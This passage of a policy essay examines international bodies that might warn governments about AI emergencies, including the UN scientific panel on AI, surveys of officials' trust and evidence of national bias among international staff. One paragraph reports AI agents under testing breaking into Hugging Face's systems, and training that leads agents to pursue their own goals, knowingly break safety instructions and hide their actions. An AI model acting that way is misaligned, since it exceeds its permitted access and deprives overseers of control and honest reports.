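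A government without its own scientists gains much less from shared data. It can download a seismic recording but may have nobody who can tell an explosion from an earthquake, so it must rely on analysis by the secretariat or a larger state. Pacific island states had this problem over Fukushima. Their regional organization hired a panel of outside scientists, who called for the water release to be delayed because they thought TEPCO's data inadequate. The islands' leaders then had to choose between their panel and the IAEA. Money for training and independent experts would help such governments, though they would still have to choose whom to believe.

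Checking also takes time. Beijing announced its results more than three months after Chinese scientists took their first seawater samples. The delay did little harm because the water was flowing out slowly and the measurements showed no danger. The accusation about a suspected test at Lop Nur came more than five years after the event, but no city had needed to be evacuated. States could not wait that long during a reactor accident or a spreading computer attack. Some evidence could also be too sensitive to share, including much of what a body watching AI might receive.

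The greatest danger is that a body that only supplies data may give no warning at all. The recording from Makanchi reached Vienna in June 2020, but the bulletin did not list the two tremors, and no public alarm followed. Floyd (2026), in *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd*, told the Geneva conference that the network could not determine the origin of everything it registers, and that its designers never meant it to work alone. This is a fair defence of a system for verifying a treaty, but an emergency body would need someone with a duty to decide whether weak evidence justified a warning, and to say how uncertain it was.

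The CTBTO's seismic and hydroacoustic stations send data to tsunami warning centres, whose staff must judge within minutes whether an undersea earthquake threatens a coast. They issue the warning before anyone has finished checking the data, and other scientists can examine the recordings afterwards.

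## The first international scientific panels on AI

The UN has a panel of scientists who summarize published research on artificial intelligence, the British government supports a similar report, and China is founding an AI organization in Shanghai. None of the three works like a tsunami warning centre, and none has yet had to tell a government that an emergency is under way. So far, their history is mostly about which governments will accept any international body as a judge of AI.

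### How the UN chose its 40 scientists

The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI through a resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. The Assembly asked the panel for an annual report on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, which should draw on existing research and be relevant to policy without prescribing it. The panel may also write shorter briefs on subjects it chooses, but military AI is outside its remit.

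In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the bargaining over the panel. Developing countries wanted governments to have a loose supervisory link to the panel and more say in nominating its experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Nearly everyone wanted to keep the big technology companies at a distance. The negotiators could not agree on details, so they settled for a vague text with no rules of procedure.

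The resolution required the Secretary-General to recommend 40 people for the Assembly to appoint as members. According to the UN's *FAQ*, an open call in the autumn of 2025 drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed them. The three bodies had to give "due consideration" to governments' nominees, exclude UN employees, and pick no more than two people of the same nationality or affiliation. The 19 women and 21 men selected have 37 nationalities, and China, Germany and the United States have two members each.

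However, the members' nationalities do not reliably show where they work. The UN's *Panel Members* lists two Americans, but at least eight of the others work for American universities or companies. Iran's member teaches at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Four members, from Ethiopia, France, Germany and Italy, work for Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. The limit of two members per affiliation did not affect them, because it applies to each company separately.

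Candidates had to disclose financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep doing so. But the public cannot see these declarations, which Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticize in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. They point out that the European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while the UN's climate panel keeps them confidential but has a standing committee to review them. They want the AI panel to publish its declarations and to have a committee that can make members step aside. Dignum served on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, so at least one of the critics supports the idea of the panel.

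### Who staffs and funds the panel

The three UN bodies that reviewed the candidates also provide the panel's secretariat. Amandeep Gill, who heads the digital office, coordinates the secretariat. According to Oweke, governments had not wanted to give that office the job, because UN agencies compete for mandates and donors and sometimes slant their advice accordingly. But the UN says that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that nobody at the UN reviews or approves the findings. The climate panel has less freedom, since governments approve its summaries line by line.

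Under the resolution, the Secretary-General had to find staff "within existing resources". When Guterres presented his 40 nominees in *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, a South African reporter reminded him that the UN expected to run out of money in July, when the panel's first report was due. Guterres answered that he had no doubt donors would come forward. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth, later gave money. Tucker and colleagues found that the report listed these donors but not the amounts they gave or any conditions they set.

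Spain also hosted the panel's first in-person meeting, in April 2026. Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez opened it by calling for AI "governed by common rules for all", according to La Moncloa's *Pedro Sánchez calls for a "responsible, humanist" artificial intelligence* (2026). He was entitled to say so, but the United States had already told the Assembly that it did not want the UN to make rules for AI.

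### The vote of February 2026

On 12 February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the list of members. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 of the 193 member states did not vote. The UN's summary of the meeting gives reasons only for the United States and Ukraine, and their reasons had little in common.

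The American delegate, speaking "with sovereignty in mind", called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She urged the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. Desmarais, in *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm*, quotes her as adding that AI governance "is not a matter for the UN to dictate". She did not accuse any panel member of bias in these remarks.

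The panel can't make rules or even recommend them, so the charge that it regulates does not fit very well. But a report with no legal force can still influence people who write laws. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, criticizes the panel on quite different grounds and also expects its work to shape policy around the world. Washington's delay is harder to explain. On the day the Assembly created the panel, the American delegation forced a vote on another resolution and cast the only vote against it, according to the UN, yet it let the AI resolution pass.

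Ukraine supported the panel but objected to one member, Andrei Neznamov, whom Russia had nominated. Ukraine's delegate had "serious reservations" about Neznamov, who he said had close links with Russian institutions and helped to manage a leading state-owned bank. Neznamov is managing director for "human-centric AI" at Sberbank and chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics.

Disqualifying members for ties to their own governments would affect others besides Neznamov. Japan's member chairs the expert committee on AI strategy under the Cabinet Office, and Australia's works for CSIRO, the national research agency. Ukraine could reply that a Russian state employee is much less free to contradict his government than a Japanese professor is. That worry is reasonable, but it applies to most Russians in senior posts, and a panel without a Russian would be unlikely to win Moscow's trust.

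In the debate, Britain asked the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements. China asked them to treat capacity-building, meaning help for countries with little AI of their own, as a "core issue". Iran wanted developing countries to be heard and to receive impartial scientific guidance.

### A British report and a Chinese organization

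The International AI Safety Report is older than the UN panel and has a simpler structure. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), Britain commissioned it from Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, after hosting a summit on AI safety in November 2023. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the latest edition, came out in February. Advisers nominated by governments gave "technical feedback only". Bengio and the writers had full discretion over the text, and he has ultimate responsibility for it. The report can record dissenting views where experts still disagree.

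The secretariat is less international than the list of advisers. It has nine people from the UK AI Security Institute, which is part of the British government, and five from Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded. The UK government (2025) says this arrangement is meant to last until the participating countries agree on a long-term international home.

The 2026 edition lists 29 countries, including China, that nominated advisers, along with the European Union, the OECD and the UN. The United States backed the first edition in 2025 but not this one. Its reasons for leaving are unclear, though Bengio said American officials had commented on earlier drafts.

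China's project is at an earlier stage. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with Guterres present. It lists Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos among the signatories and describes an independent, Shanghai-based intergovernmental organization that will promote cooperation and keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair". The announcement does not mention inspections, alerts or who will choose the staff.

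*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a private discussion held a week later, where experts noted that no Western country and few African ones had joined. They saw the event as more about optics than commitments. Joining does not seem to mean choosing a side, though, since Kazakhstan had joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on supply chains for chips and AI, only three weeks before it signed in Shanghai.

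| | UN panel | International AI Safety Report | World AI Cooperation Organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 40 experts of 37 nationalities | Writers led by one chair; advisers from 29 named countries and three organizations | 29 signatory states |
| Staff | Three UN bodies | UK AI Security Institute and Mila | Headquarters in Shanghai; staffing not announced |
| China | Voted for the members | Nominated an adviser | Founder |
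| Russia | Voted for the members | Not on the published list | Signed |
| United States | Voted against | Took part in 2025, not in 2026 | Has not signed |

### What a balanced membership achieved

Russia, China and the European Union's members all voted for the same 40 people to serve on the UN's scientific panel on AI, even during a war in Europe. Ukraine was the only speaker in the UN's summary to object to any of them. The panel presented its report in July at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting in Geneva. More than one expert in Tanner and colleagues' discussion thought the meeting had given developing countries their first real chance to influence how the world governs AI. A list of members drawn up in London or Shanghai would probably not have been received as well.

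Balanced membership could not answer the American objection that the UN lacks authority, and adding a third American member would not have changed that. The United States also dropped out of the International AI Safety Report, which is not a UN body and gives the final say to a scientist from an allied country. China nominated an adviser to the same report, even though British officials largely run it. The make-up of the body does not seem to have decided either country's choice. The United States has not stayed away entirely, since it sent a White House adviser to the Geneva meeting.

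Having members from rival states on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has also done less for its findings than it could have. The panel's *Preliminary Report*, published on 1 July 2026, centers on a warning that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. The co-chairs, Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought that would politicize the evidence. Salvaggio argues that trying to be neutral made the report political anyway, because it defines AI in a way that leaves out the people who build it.

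Tucker and colleagues make what seems to me the more damaging criticism for a body that rivals are supposed to trust.

The report presents a broad consensus and says only that "no member endorses every point". Readers therefore cannot tell whether the Chinese and American members agreed that a particular danger exists or merely did not object to the sentence describing it. An official in Beijing who doubts a claim about Chinese models would learn a good deal from knowing that both Chinese members had endorsed it.

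Agreement between the two scientific reports is also weaker confirmation than it appears, because some of the same scientists work on both. Bengio leads the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, and two more members of the panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report. A government that distrusts these scientists will not be much reassured when both reports reach the same conclusion.

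### From annual reports to urgent alerts

The UN calls its panel an "early-warning system", but the resolution gives it no sensors and no right to enter a laboratory or question a company. The panel's report estimates that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, task length would grow between threefold and eightfold from one annual report to the next.

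The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI came closest to issuing an alert on 21 September 2026, when its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced a brief on an incident from that summer. AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The panel concluded that the obvious lesson was about neglected cybersecurity, but that the graver concern was training methods that can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not treat the uncertainty as reassuring.

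The panel had planned briefs on other subjects, so this one showed that it could change course in response to an event. It also criticized practices at a leading American company without needing any government's consent. But experts had been discussing the breach by 23 July, 60 days before the brief appeared. The incident was over, and no government had to decide within hours whether to believe the panel.

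Part of the delay may come from how the panel's 40 members reach agreement. Suppose each member takes a day on average to approve a text, on the same assumptions as for Khrushchev's three heads. A majority of 21 would have approved it after about 18 hours, but all 40 would take more than four days. The resolution does not specify whether the panel needs a majority or unanimity. Five months after Britain asked for published procedures, Tucker and colleagues were still asking how the panel decides when its members disagree.

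A panel that works from published material can also discuss only incidents that somebody discloses. If American companies disclose more accidents than Chinese ones, most of its briefs will be about American companies, however fairly it treats each case. Americans would then have a complaint similar to Iran's about inspectors who follow up one side's intelligence.

The votes of February 2026 are weak evidence of how governments would receive an alert. Approving a list of scientists required almost nothing of the 117 governments. China supported the panel, which has not yet accused a Chinese laboratory of anything. China also supported the inquiry into COVID-19, but later refused audits of laboratories in Wuhan. American opposition is equally weak evidence, because the United States acted on WHO's Ebola alert within a day, four months after leaving the organization.

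Governments may also judge an alert by what its authors have said elsewhere. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, which he posted two days after the brief, Bengio told the Council that it faced an "unprecedented threat" from AI agents that had acted against instructions. He may well be right, but a government that already suspects the panel of alarmism could cite the speech as a reason to discount the panel's next warning, even if the other 39 members had checked every line.

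## What surveys show about officials' trust in international bodies

The UN votes on AI don't show why governments voted as they did, but researchers have surveyed officials directly about trust. In the largest survey, officials deferred to international bodies they considered partial about as much as to those they considered impartial. This counts against the idea that an impartial staff will make alerts believable, but the survey covered routine advice on subjects such as tax and farming, not emergency alerts.

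### Ministry officials in 121 countries

In 2016 researchers at the University of Potsdam wrote to the heads of policy units in ministries, central banks and public agencies in 121 countries. Each unit dealt with one of eight subjects, four in agriculture and four in finance. The officials judged the secretariats active in their subject, from a list of nine that included those of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Bank and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Liese, Herold and colleagues (2021) report in *The heart of bureaucratic power* a response rate of 38 per cent, with 362 questionnaires and 1,785 judgements of individual secretariats. Almost half the officials had worked on their subject for more than ten years.

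The main question measured what the researchers call expert authority. Officials rated, on a seven-point scale, how far their unit considered a secretariat's advice because it saw the secretariat as an expert whose advice needed no further checking. This is a strict measure, since an official who follows advice only after checking it would give a low rating. The researchers also asked whether the secretariat represented some countries' interests more than others', whether it favoured certain values or ideologies, and how much it helped to deal with global challenges. They used the size of each country's economy as a rough guide to its ministries' expertise.

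| What might go with higher expert authority | Link, allowing for the other three rows | Link with further controls as well |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the secretariat deals effectively with global challenges | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| A smaller national economy | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Belief that the secretariat favours no ideology | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Belief that the secretariat favours no country | −0.04 | −0.05 |

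These figures are in standard deviations, which measure how widely the answers vary. On average, an official who rated a secretariat's effectiveness one standard deviation higher than a colleague did also rated its authority about half a standard deviation higher. The analysis also controlled for whether the advice suited the country's existing preferences, whether the organization could compel a government to follow it, and whether others were pressing the ministry to do so.

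Perceived impartiality had no detectable link with authority. The first estimate has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.15 to 0.07, which rules out a strong positive link across the whole sample. Because a fair body may also work better, controlling for effectiveness could have hidden a benefit of impartiality, but Liese and colleagues found the same result when they left effectiveness out.

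The survey's design limits what this means for alerts, because the calculation compares officials' opinions of the same secretariat on the same subject, such as the IMF on tax. Officials who thought the IMF was biased deferred to it about as much as those who did not, but this cannot show how much authority the IMF would lose if it became openly partisan.

The question about impartiality also did not cover which countries officials thought the secretariat favoured. An official who thought it favoured her own country and one who thought it favoured a rival would both have called it partial. If the first therefore trusted it more and the second trusted it less, the two effects would cancel out in the measured link between perceived impartiality and trust. Kydd's first model of mediators predicts this difference in trust.

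Finally, few answers in the survey concerned unwelcome advice, its closest equivalent to an alert about a government's own laboratory. Liese and colleagues looked separately at advice that did not fit national preferences and again found no link with impartiality. But they had only 94 such judgements, and the confidence interval, about −0.31 to 0.19, is wide enough that they could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

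The same officials answered every question in one sitting, so the link with effectiveness may arise partly because those who liked a secretariat rated it highly on everything. General liking cannot explain the whole link, because it should have raised the ratings for impartiality too.

The finding about small economies is less surprising but probably matters more for alerts. The officials most willing to defer without checking came from the countries least able to afford their own experts. The rivals that an AI alert body would most need to persuade have some of the world's largest economies, and will want to check its alerts themselves.

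### Why officials disagree about bias

Officials in different countries often disagree about whether an international organization is impartial, which suggests that impartiality is not simply a matter of its rules. *Birds of a feather?* (Heinzel, Richter and colleagues, 2020) examines the answers about the IMF and the World Bank from the same survey, so it is not independent confirmation. It uses 290 usable judgements from officials who dealt with monetary policy, banking regulation, tax or government debt. About 43 per cent of the judgements were that the secretariat's work was impartial. Thirty per cent of officials thought the IMF was biased towards particular countries, and 35 per cent thought the World Bank was. The rest judged the secretariat neither impartial nor biased.

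Both organizations give their largest shareholders the most votes, and Americans and Europeans share the top jobs by informal arrangement. Heinzel and colleagues expected officials to notice bias mainly when their own country did not benefit from it. They tested four possible reasons an official might see bias: too few votes for the official's country, too few of its nationals on the staff, political distance from the United States, and different ideas about economic policy.

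Officials from countries whose voting share was smaller than their share of the world economy were not detectably more likely to see bias. The researchers also found no consistent link between seeing bias and a country's closeness to the United States, which they measured by votes in the UN General Assembly.

Shared ideas had the most support. The researchers measured them in three ways:

- Officials rated how well the secretariat's advice fitted their country's policy approach. Each extra point on the seven-point scale raised the odds of an "impartial" verdict by 42 per cent.
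- A conservative American think tank, the Heritage Foundation, ranks countries by how free their markets are. Each step up the five-step scale raised the odds by 80 per cent.
- A graduate degree from an American economics department made the odds almost four times as high, though the researchers had this information for only about a third of officials and the result was only weakly significant.

For an official who started with a 43 per cent chance of calling the secretariat impartial, one extra point of fit would raise that chance to about 52 per cent, and one step towards freer markets would raise it to 58 per cent. Perceived fit could be a result of trust rather than a cause, since an official who already trusts the IMF may be inclined to see its advice as suiting her country. The researchers added the other two measures because they are less open to that objection.

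The evidence on staff numbers is mixed. In one of the three main calculations, officials from countries with too few staff were clearly less likely to see impartiality. A country one standard deviation worse off would have had a 29 per cent chance of an "impartial" verdict instead of 43 per cent. In the other two calculations, the link was too uncertain to count as a finding. When the two groups of officials were examined separately, the link appeared among central bankers with either of the first two measures of ideas, but not among finance ministry officials. Fit with national policy mattered a great deal for finance ministry officials but made almost no difference for central bankers. These groups are small, and the contrast may not hold in a larger sample.

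Officials thus seem to judge a secretariat's fairness partly by whether they agree with it. This matters less for radiation alerts, because governments broadly agree on what dose is dangerous. They agree much less on which AI behaviour is dangerous. A government that thinks AI risks are exaggerated may see bias in an alert even if some of its own nationals helped to write it, particularly if those nationals share the secretariat's assumptions. Heinzel and colleagues recommend that international organizations diversify their intellectual approaches as well as their voting rules. For an alert body, that would mean employing some people who doubt that such emergencies are likely.

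### What secretariats' own staff expect

Tokhi, Binder and Ebetürk (2024), in the working draft *How Do International Organizations Elicit Compliance?*, describe a 2021 online experiment in which they asked staff of 35 international organizations, including the IAEA, what makes governments obey the rules. They invited about 12,000 people, and 978 completed it.

Each person read a description of an invented organization and judged how far its members would comply with its rules. The researchers varied four features at random, so that the descriptions came in 16 versions:

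- The staff produced the organization's expert knowledge alone or with outside experts.
- The secretariat relied on governments' own reports, or also used other sources, including its own inspections.
- The organization could publicly shame states that broke the rules, or could impose economic sanctions on them.
- A few powerful states dominated decisions, or every member could take part.

Sanctions raised expected compliance by 0.17 points on a scale from −2 to 2, and open decision-making raised it by about 0.15. Inspections added 0.08 and outside experts 0.06, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. All four effects are small, and together the features explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in the answers.

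Inspections may still matter. The estimate of their effect is uncertain enough that it could be as large as that of sanctions, and the gap between inspections and open decision-making is well within the margin of error. The question was also about obedience to rules, whereas a government that receives an alert about a rival first has to decide whether it is true. Inspections might increase governments' belief in alerts much more than their obedience to rules.

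Tokhi and colleagues chose staff of international organizations because they know their organizations well, and describe these staff as impartial because of their position. A suspicious government would dispute that impartiality. The experiment shows what international staff in Vienna or Geneva believe about government officials in Beijing or Washington, who might have answered quite differently.

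### Who sits on the panel

An experiment with the American public tested a situation closer to an accusation by an international body. In August 2019, Chow and Han (2022, *Descriptive Legitimacy and International Organizations*) asked 2,557 adults to imagine a surge of refugees at the border with Mexico. In the scenario, the UN's refugee agency sends eight experts to inspect Mexican detention centres holding people waiting to enter the United States. Each participant saw photographs of one of four versions of the panel: white men, men of several races, white men and women, or men and women of several races. The panel then either criticized the handling of the refugees or found nothing wrong.

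When the panel consisted of eight white men, 39 per cent of people thought its decision-making was fair and about 43 per cent trusted it. When it included men and women of several races, 52 per cent thought its decision-making was fair and 54 per cent trusted it. Varying only the members' race or only their sex made little difference to how fair people thought the decision-making was. The mixed panel was also more persuasive about its conclusion, but only when it cleared the authorities. When it criticised them, its make-up did not significantly change how many people thought the outcome was good for refugees or for Americans.

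The panel's verdict mattered at least as much as its membership. Among Democrats, 58 per cent called the panel fair after a critical report, and among Republicans 65 per cent did so after a favourable one. Neither party had a majority that called it fair after the opposite report. Republicans were the closest the study came to an accused party, because Donald Trump, a Republican, was president and refugee policy was closely associated with him. The make-up of the panel had no significant effect on them.

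Chow and Han repeated the experiment with 2,901 people in October 2021 and largely reproduced the results. Some of these people saw a country's name beside each photograph, which hardly changed their answers. But the eight countries were European or Latin American, and none was China or Russia, so the experiment could not show how Americans would react to a rival's national on the panel. Chow and Han also warn that their results may not apply to military and security matters.

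Diplomats might care more than the public about the nationality of an organization's staff. For *Unpacking the Bureaucratic Representation–Legitimacy Relationship in International Organizations*, Badache (2022) interviewed 46 diplomats, UN Secretariat staff and personnel experts, mostly without recording them because the subject was so sensitive. Diplomats from rich countries argued that a state that pays a large share of the budget should have its people on the staff, while those from smaller countries argued that membership alone gave them a claim. Both groups described the states as owners of the organization.

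Secretariat staff knew that a team's nationalities could affect how outsiders saw it, and they considered nationality when deciding whom to send to meetings with diplomats. One official whose department dealt with political disputes told Badache that the department had to show member states "that we are impartial" and not serving anyone else's interests.

Badache's interviews are weaker evidence that this works. All the remarks she quotes to connect a mixed staff with impartiality come from Secretariat employees and a personnel expert. The diplomats she quotes talk about fairness between states, their share of posts and useful local knowledge. She also asked people what justified the principle of wide geographical recruitment, a question that invites reasons in its favour.

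Her most useful finding for an alert body may be that most diplomats did not know how many of their nationals worked for the Secretariat, but knew exactly how many held posts in its top two ranks. The UN sets each country a target range for staff numbers, but in 2018 the targets covered only 24 per cent of professional posts and did not distinguish between junior officials and directors. A government could therefore be within its target range and still feel shut out. One UN employee said the targets had no influence at all on recruitment. The interviews do not address how nationals behave once they are in senior posts.

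### What a study of alerts would have to measure

No official in these studies was asked to act on a warning within hours, or told that a rival was the source of the danger. A study that did so would have to begin with duty officers, technical analysts and the advisers who wake a minister, since they would receive the alert. It would need participants from both rival states, because the main question is whether the same alert persuades one side and not the other.

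The researchers would ask each official how likely an emergency seemed before and after the alert. The difference measures how much the official learned from the sender. A single rating of trust cannot measure this, because an official who already expected an accident might act on an alert even from a body she despised. The researchers would also need to replace the usual question about bias with two, asking how likely the body is to raise a false alarm about this country and how likely it is to keep quiet about a real accident there. As the earlier example showed, officials who suspect the body of alarmism give its alerts less weight, but those who suspect it of concealment discount only its all-clears.

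A survey would have to ask officials to rate the body's impartiality before they read an alert about their own country, ideally some weeks before. If they rated it afterwards, some would call it biased because they disliked the news, much as Republicans and Democrats judged the refugee panel by its verdict.

Researchers should randomly vary the alert each official receives. It could concern her own country, a rival or a third state, and come with or without the underlying data. The issuing body could be one with or without a recent false alarm, and her government's sensors could confirm the alert or show nothing. The researchers would record what she would do in the next hour and how long she took to decide. They would have to measure belief separately from action, because governments can accept a warning and still wait, as many did after WHO declared COVID-19 an international emergency in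 January 2020.

The main obstacle is surveying enough officials. Suppose half of officials would act on an alert from an ordinary body, and 60 per cent would if the body had a more balanced staff. Researchers would need to survey nearly 800 officials to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. They would need roughly four times as many, or about 3,100, to test whether a balanced staff makes a difference of that size only when the official's own country is accused.

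In the Potsdam survey, 38 per cent of officials replied, but most surveys of this kind have much lower response rates. *Incentivizing Responses in International Organization Elite Surveys* (2024) reports that about 8 per cent of the World Bank staff approached answered a survey without a reward, and that offering a chance to win a shopping voucher lowered this to about 5 per cent. At an 8 per cent response rate, even the simpler study would need some 10,000 invitations. Two rival governments are unlikely to have that many people who handle alerts, or to let them answer.

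Researchers could learn more from fewer officials by giving each one several different alerts, or by adding questions to exercises that governments already hold, such as the nuclear test inspectors' exercise in Namibia. Organizers could ask the players, including those who play the inspected state, what they believed before and after seeing the data. Their answers would still be somewhat unreliable, because nobody in an exercise has to pay for a needless evacuation or explain it to voters.

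## Staff nationality, loaned staff and the choice of a head

Khrushchev said in 1960 that no official could treat rival camps fairly, and Hammarskjöld answered that a conscientious one could. Surveys cannot settle this because they measure what people believe about a secretariat, not how its officials act. Researchers have since compared the decisions of individual international officials across countries and cases. Officials' ideas clearly affect their work, but the evidence that they favour their own countries is mixed, and much of it concerns Americans.

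### Ideas at the International Monetary Fund

When a country borrows from the IMF, a staff member called a mission chief negotiates the policy changes it must make in return. The governments on the IMF's board approve these conditions but rarely redraft them. In *Biased bureaucrats and the policies of international organizations*, Lang, Wellner and Kentikelenis (2024) followed 835 mission chiefs from 1980 to 2016. They read 15,790 loan conditions and noted which limited public spending, raised taxes or opened markets.

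A chief who sets many conditions may simply have worked in countries with worse problems. The researchers therefore measured each chief's leanings only from their work in other countries, adjusting for the year and for how the IMF usually treated those countries. They then checked whether these leanings predicted the conditions in the country being studied.

Chiefs had a modest effect on the conditions set. A chief whose record elsewhere was one standard deviation more demanding than average set about 6 per cent more conditions, or roughly two extra. A chief who leaned towards tax rises by the same margin set about 13 per cent more conditions that raised taxes, and one who leaned towards opening markets set about 5 per cent more conditions that opened them. Conditions on debt and finance, which are fairly standard, hardly varied with the chief.

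Education seems to be part of the explanation. Chiefs from Harvard and similar American universities, whose economists are more sympathetic to government intervention, set about 13 per cent fewer spending limits than chiefs from universities outside the two American camps the researchers compared. In Bolivia in 1999, a chief trained at the University of Chicago, known for favoring free markets, replaced one trained at Yale and immediately added conditions on privatizing state companies. People may choose universities that suit their views, so the teaching may not have caused the difference.

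Lang and colleagues did not examine whether officials favour their own countries, but they found that personal leanings showed most where officials had discretion. Fixed criteria for issuing an alert would therefore give those leanings less influence. They also found no significant effect of chiefs' leanings in countries that usually vote with the United States at the UN, and they think this is because Washington intervenes in those cases. If so, the staff's own views matter least in the cases a great power cares about, which would include an accident in a rival's laboratory.

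### Judges chosen by lottery

National bias is harder to measure because governments often influence who handles their case. The World Trade Organization's appeal court, the Appellate Body, avoided this problem by using a lottery to decide which three of its seven judges would hear each appeal. Chance therefore determined whether a country accused of breaking trade rules had a compatriot among the judges hearing its case.

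Pauwelyn and Pelc (2025), in *Are WTO rulings biased?*, used this lottery to study 25 years of rulings and found no general national bias. Their detailed figures are in a working paper, *Can Judicial Norms Protect Against Political Pressure?* (2021). Arias (2023), in *Impartiality & US Influence in International Trade Courts*, used the same lottery but found that a country that appealed was 8 to 12 percentage points more likely to win a claim if one of the judges was a compatriot, and that the United States accounted for the effect.

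| What the researchers counted | With a compatriot judge | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Findings against the accused country, all countries | 62% | 72% |
| Findings against the United States | 65% | 70% |
| Findings against the European Union | 44% | 72% |
| American claims on appeal that the judges accepted (Arias) | 32% | 14% |

The first three rows come from the working paper. Only the European gap is statistically significant. It is based on 28 disputes, and it becomes smaller and uncertain once the researchers allow for the subject of the case and other differences. Finding "no evidence of bias" does not rule out a moderate bias, because the margin of error around the first row runs from a 3-point disadvantage for the accused country to a 22-point advantage.

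The two studies also count claims differently. Arias counts 1,606 claims separately, and a single dispute can contain more than 50, so a few very large disputes may strongly affect his raw figures. Pauwelyn and Pelc average the claims within each dispute, though they report that counting claims separately made no difference to their results. It is hard to say which study is right.

The studies agree more closely on what happens when one judge stands out. In the working paper, rulings were 29 per cent more favourable to the accused country when one of its nationals chaired the three-judge panel. With an American in the chair, there were 39 per cent fewer findings against the United States. The odds of a dissenting opinion were also an estimated five to fourteen times higher when one of the judges came from the accused country. The explanation offered is that a unanimous ruling protects judges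 because a government cannot tell whom to blame, but it can blame a chairman or a judge who declined to dissent.

This is plausible, but the data are limited. The judges elected their chairman, so the lottery does not rule out selection bias in that comparison. Americans presided in 14 disputes against the United States, and Europeans in only two against the EU. Judges wrote nine separate opinions in 123 reports.

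*Decision Making on the World Court* (Dyevre, 2025) found a similar pattern among judges at the International Court of Justice. In split decisions, they divide along much the same lines as their home governments do in the General Assembly. The study covered only these decisions, where politics is most likely to show.

Secretariat officials do some of the same work as judges. According to *WTO Rulings and the Veil of Anonymity*, staff appear to write most of the text of the WTO's lower-level rulings, especially in the most important disputes. A government that worries only about the judges named on a ruling may therefore overlook the staff who wrote most of it.

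### How governments keep a hold on their nationals

A government can influence an official without giving instructions. Merit Janow, an American on the Appellate Body, wrote that American officials avoided even extended small talk with her at parties. But according to the working paper, the United States blocked second terms for her and for a later American judge, Jennifer Hillman, after judges began to publish dissents. Their successors could infer from this what Washington expected.

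Home governments have the most control over staff on secondment, such as UNSCOM's inspectors in Iraq. During the Cold War, Moscow lent the UN nearly all the Soviet nationals on its staff, on short contracts, and made them hand over part of their salaries. Western governments also lent staff, including more than a hundred military officers they provided free of charge to the UN's peacekeeping department in the mid-1990s. Poorer countries complained that they could not afford to do the same, and in 1997 the General Assembly restricted the practice.

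When a secretariat needs a skill found only in governments, it can hire a specialist on unpaid leave from their home government and pay the salary itself. The government would no longer be paying someone who checks its rivals, but it would still control the specialist's return to their old job, which is a real weakness.

Short contracts have a similar effect even when the organization pays. The IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) normally limit professional staff to about seven years. This keeps their expertise current, but an inspector in her sixth year needs another job, and the most likely employer may be a government. Before then, she may also need the head's goodwill to have her contract renewed. In the early 1950s, UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, declined to renew the contracts of several Americans who had refused to answer their government's questions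 about their loyalty. An international tribunal ruled for the employees. It reasoned in one judgment, which Tavadian quotes, that a head who helped one government investigate its nationals would have to do the same for all 72 members. An official whose contract lapses without a stated reason would find it much harder to bring such a case.

Governments also treat certain senior posts as theirs. For most of the past two decades, an American has run the UN's political department, a Frenchman its peacekeeping, a Briton its humanitarian office and a Chinese diplomat its economic department. The General Assembly has repeatedly said that no post belongs to any country. Powerful states would probably defend the custom as a way to keep themselves interested in the UN. But an official who owes the job to a government's nomination, and knows that the same government will nominate the successor, has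 an obvious reason to stay on good terms with it.

Secretariats may also match staff to governments on their own initiative. In *Individuals in Institutions*, Clark, Dolan and Hanson (2025) studied 3,643 World Bank team leaders and 431 IMF representatives. The two organizations tended to send people with Western nationalities and elite degrees to richer and more powerful countries. The researchers suggest that managers want cooperation and expect governments to judge staff by their nationality and degrees. A Cameroonian economist at the Bank reported that a European government had refused to work with him.

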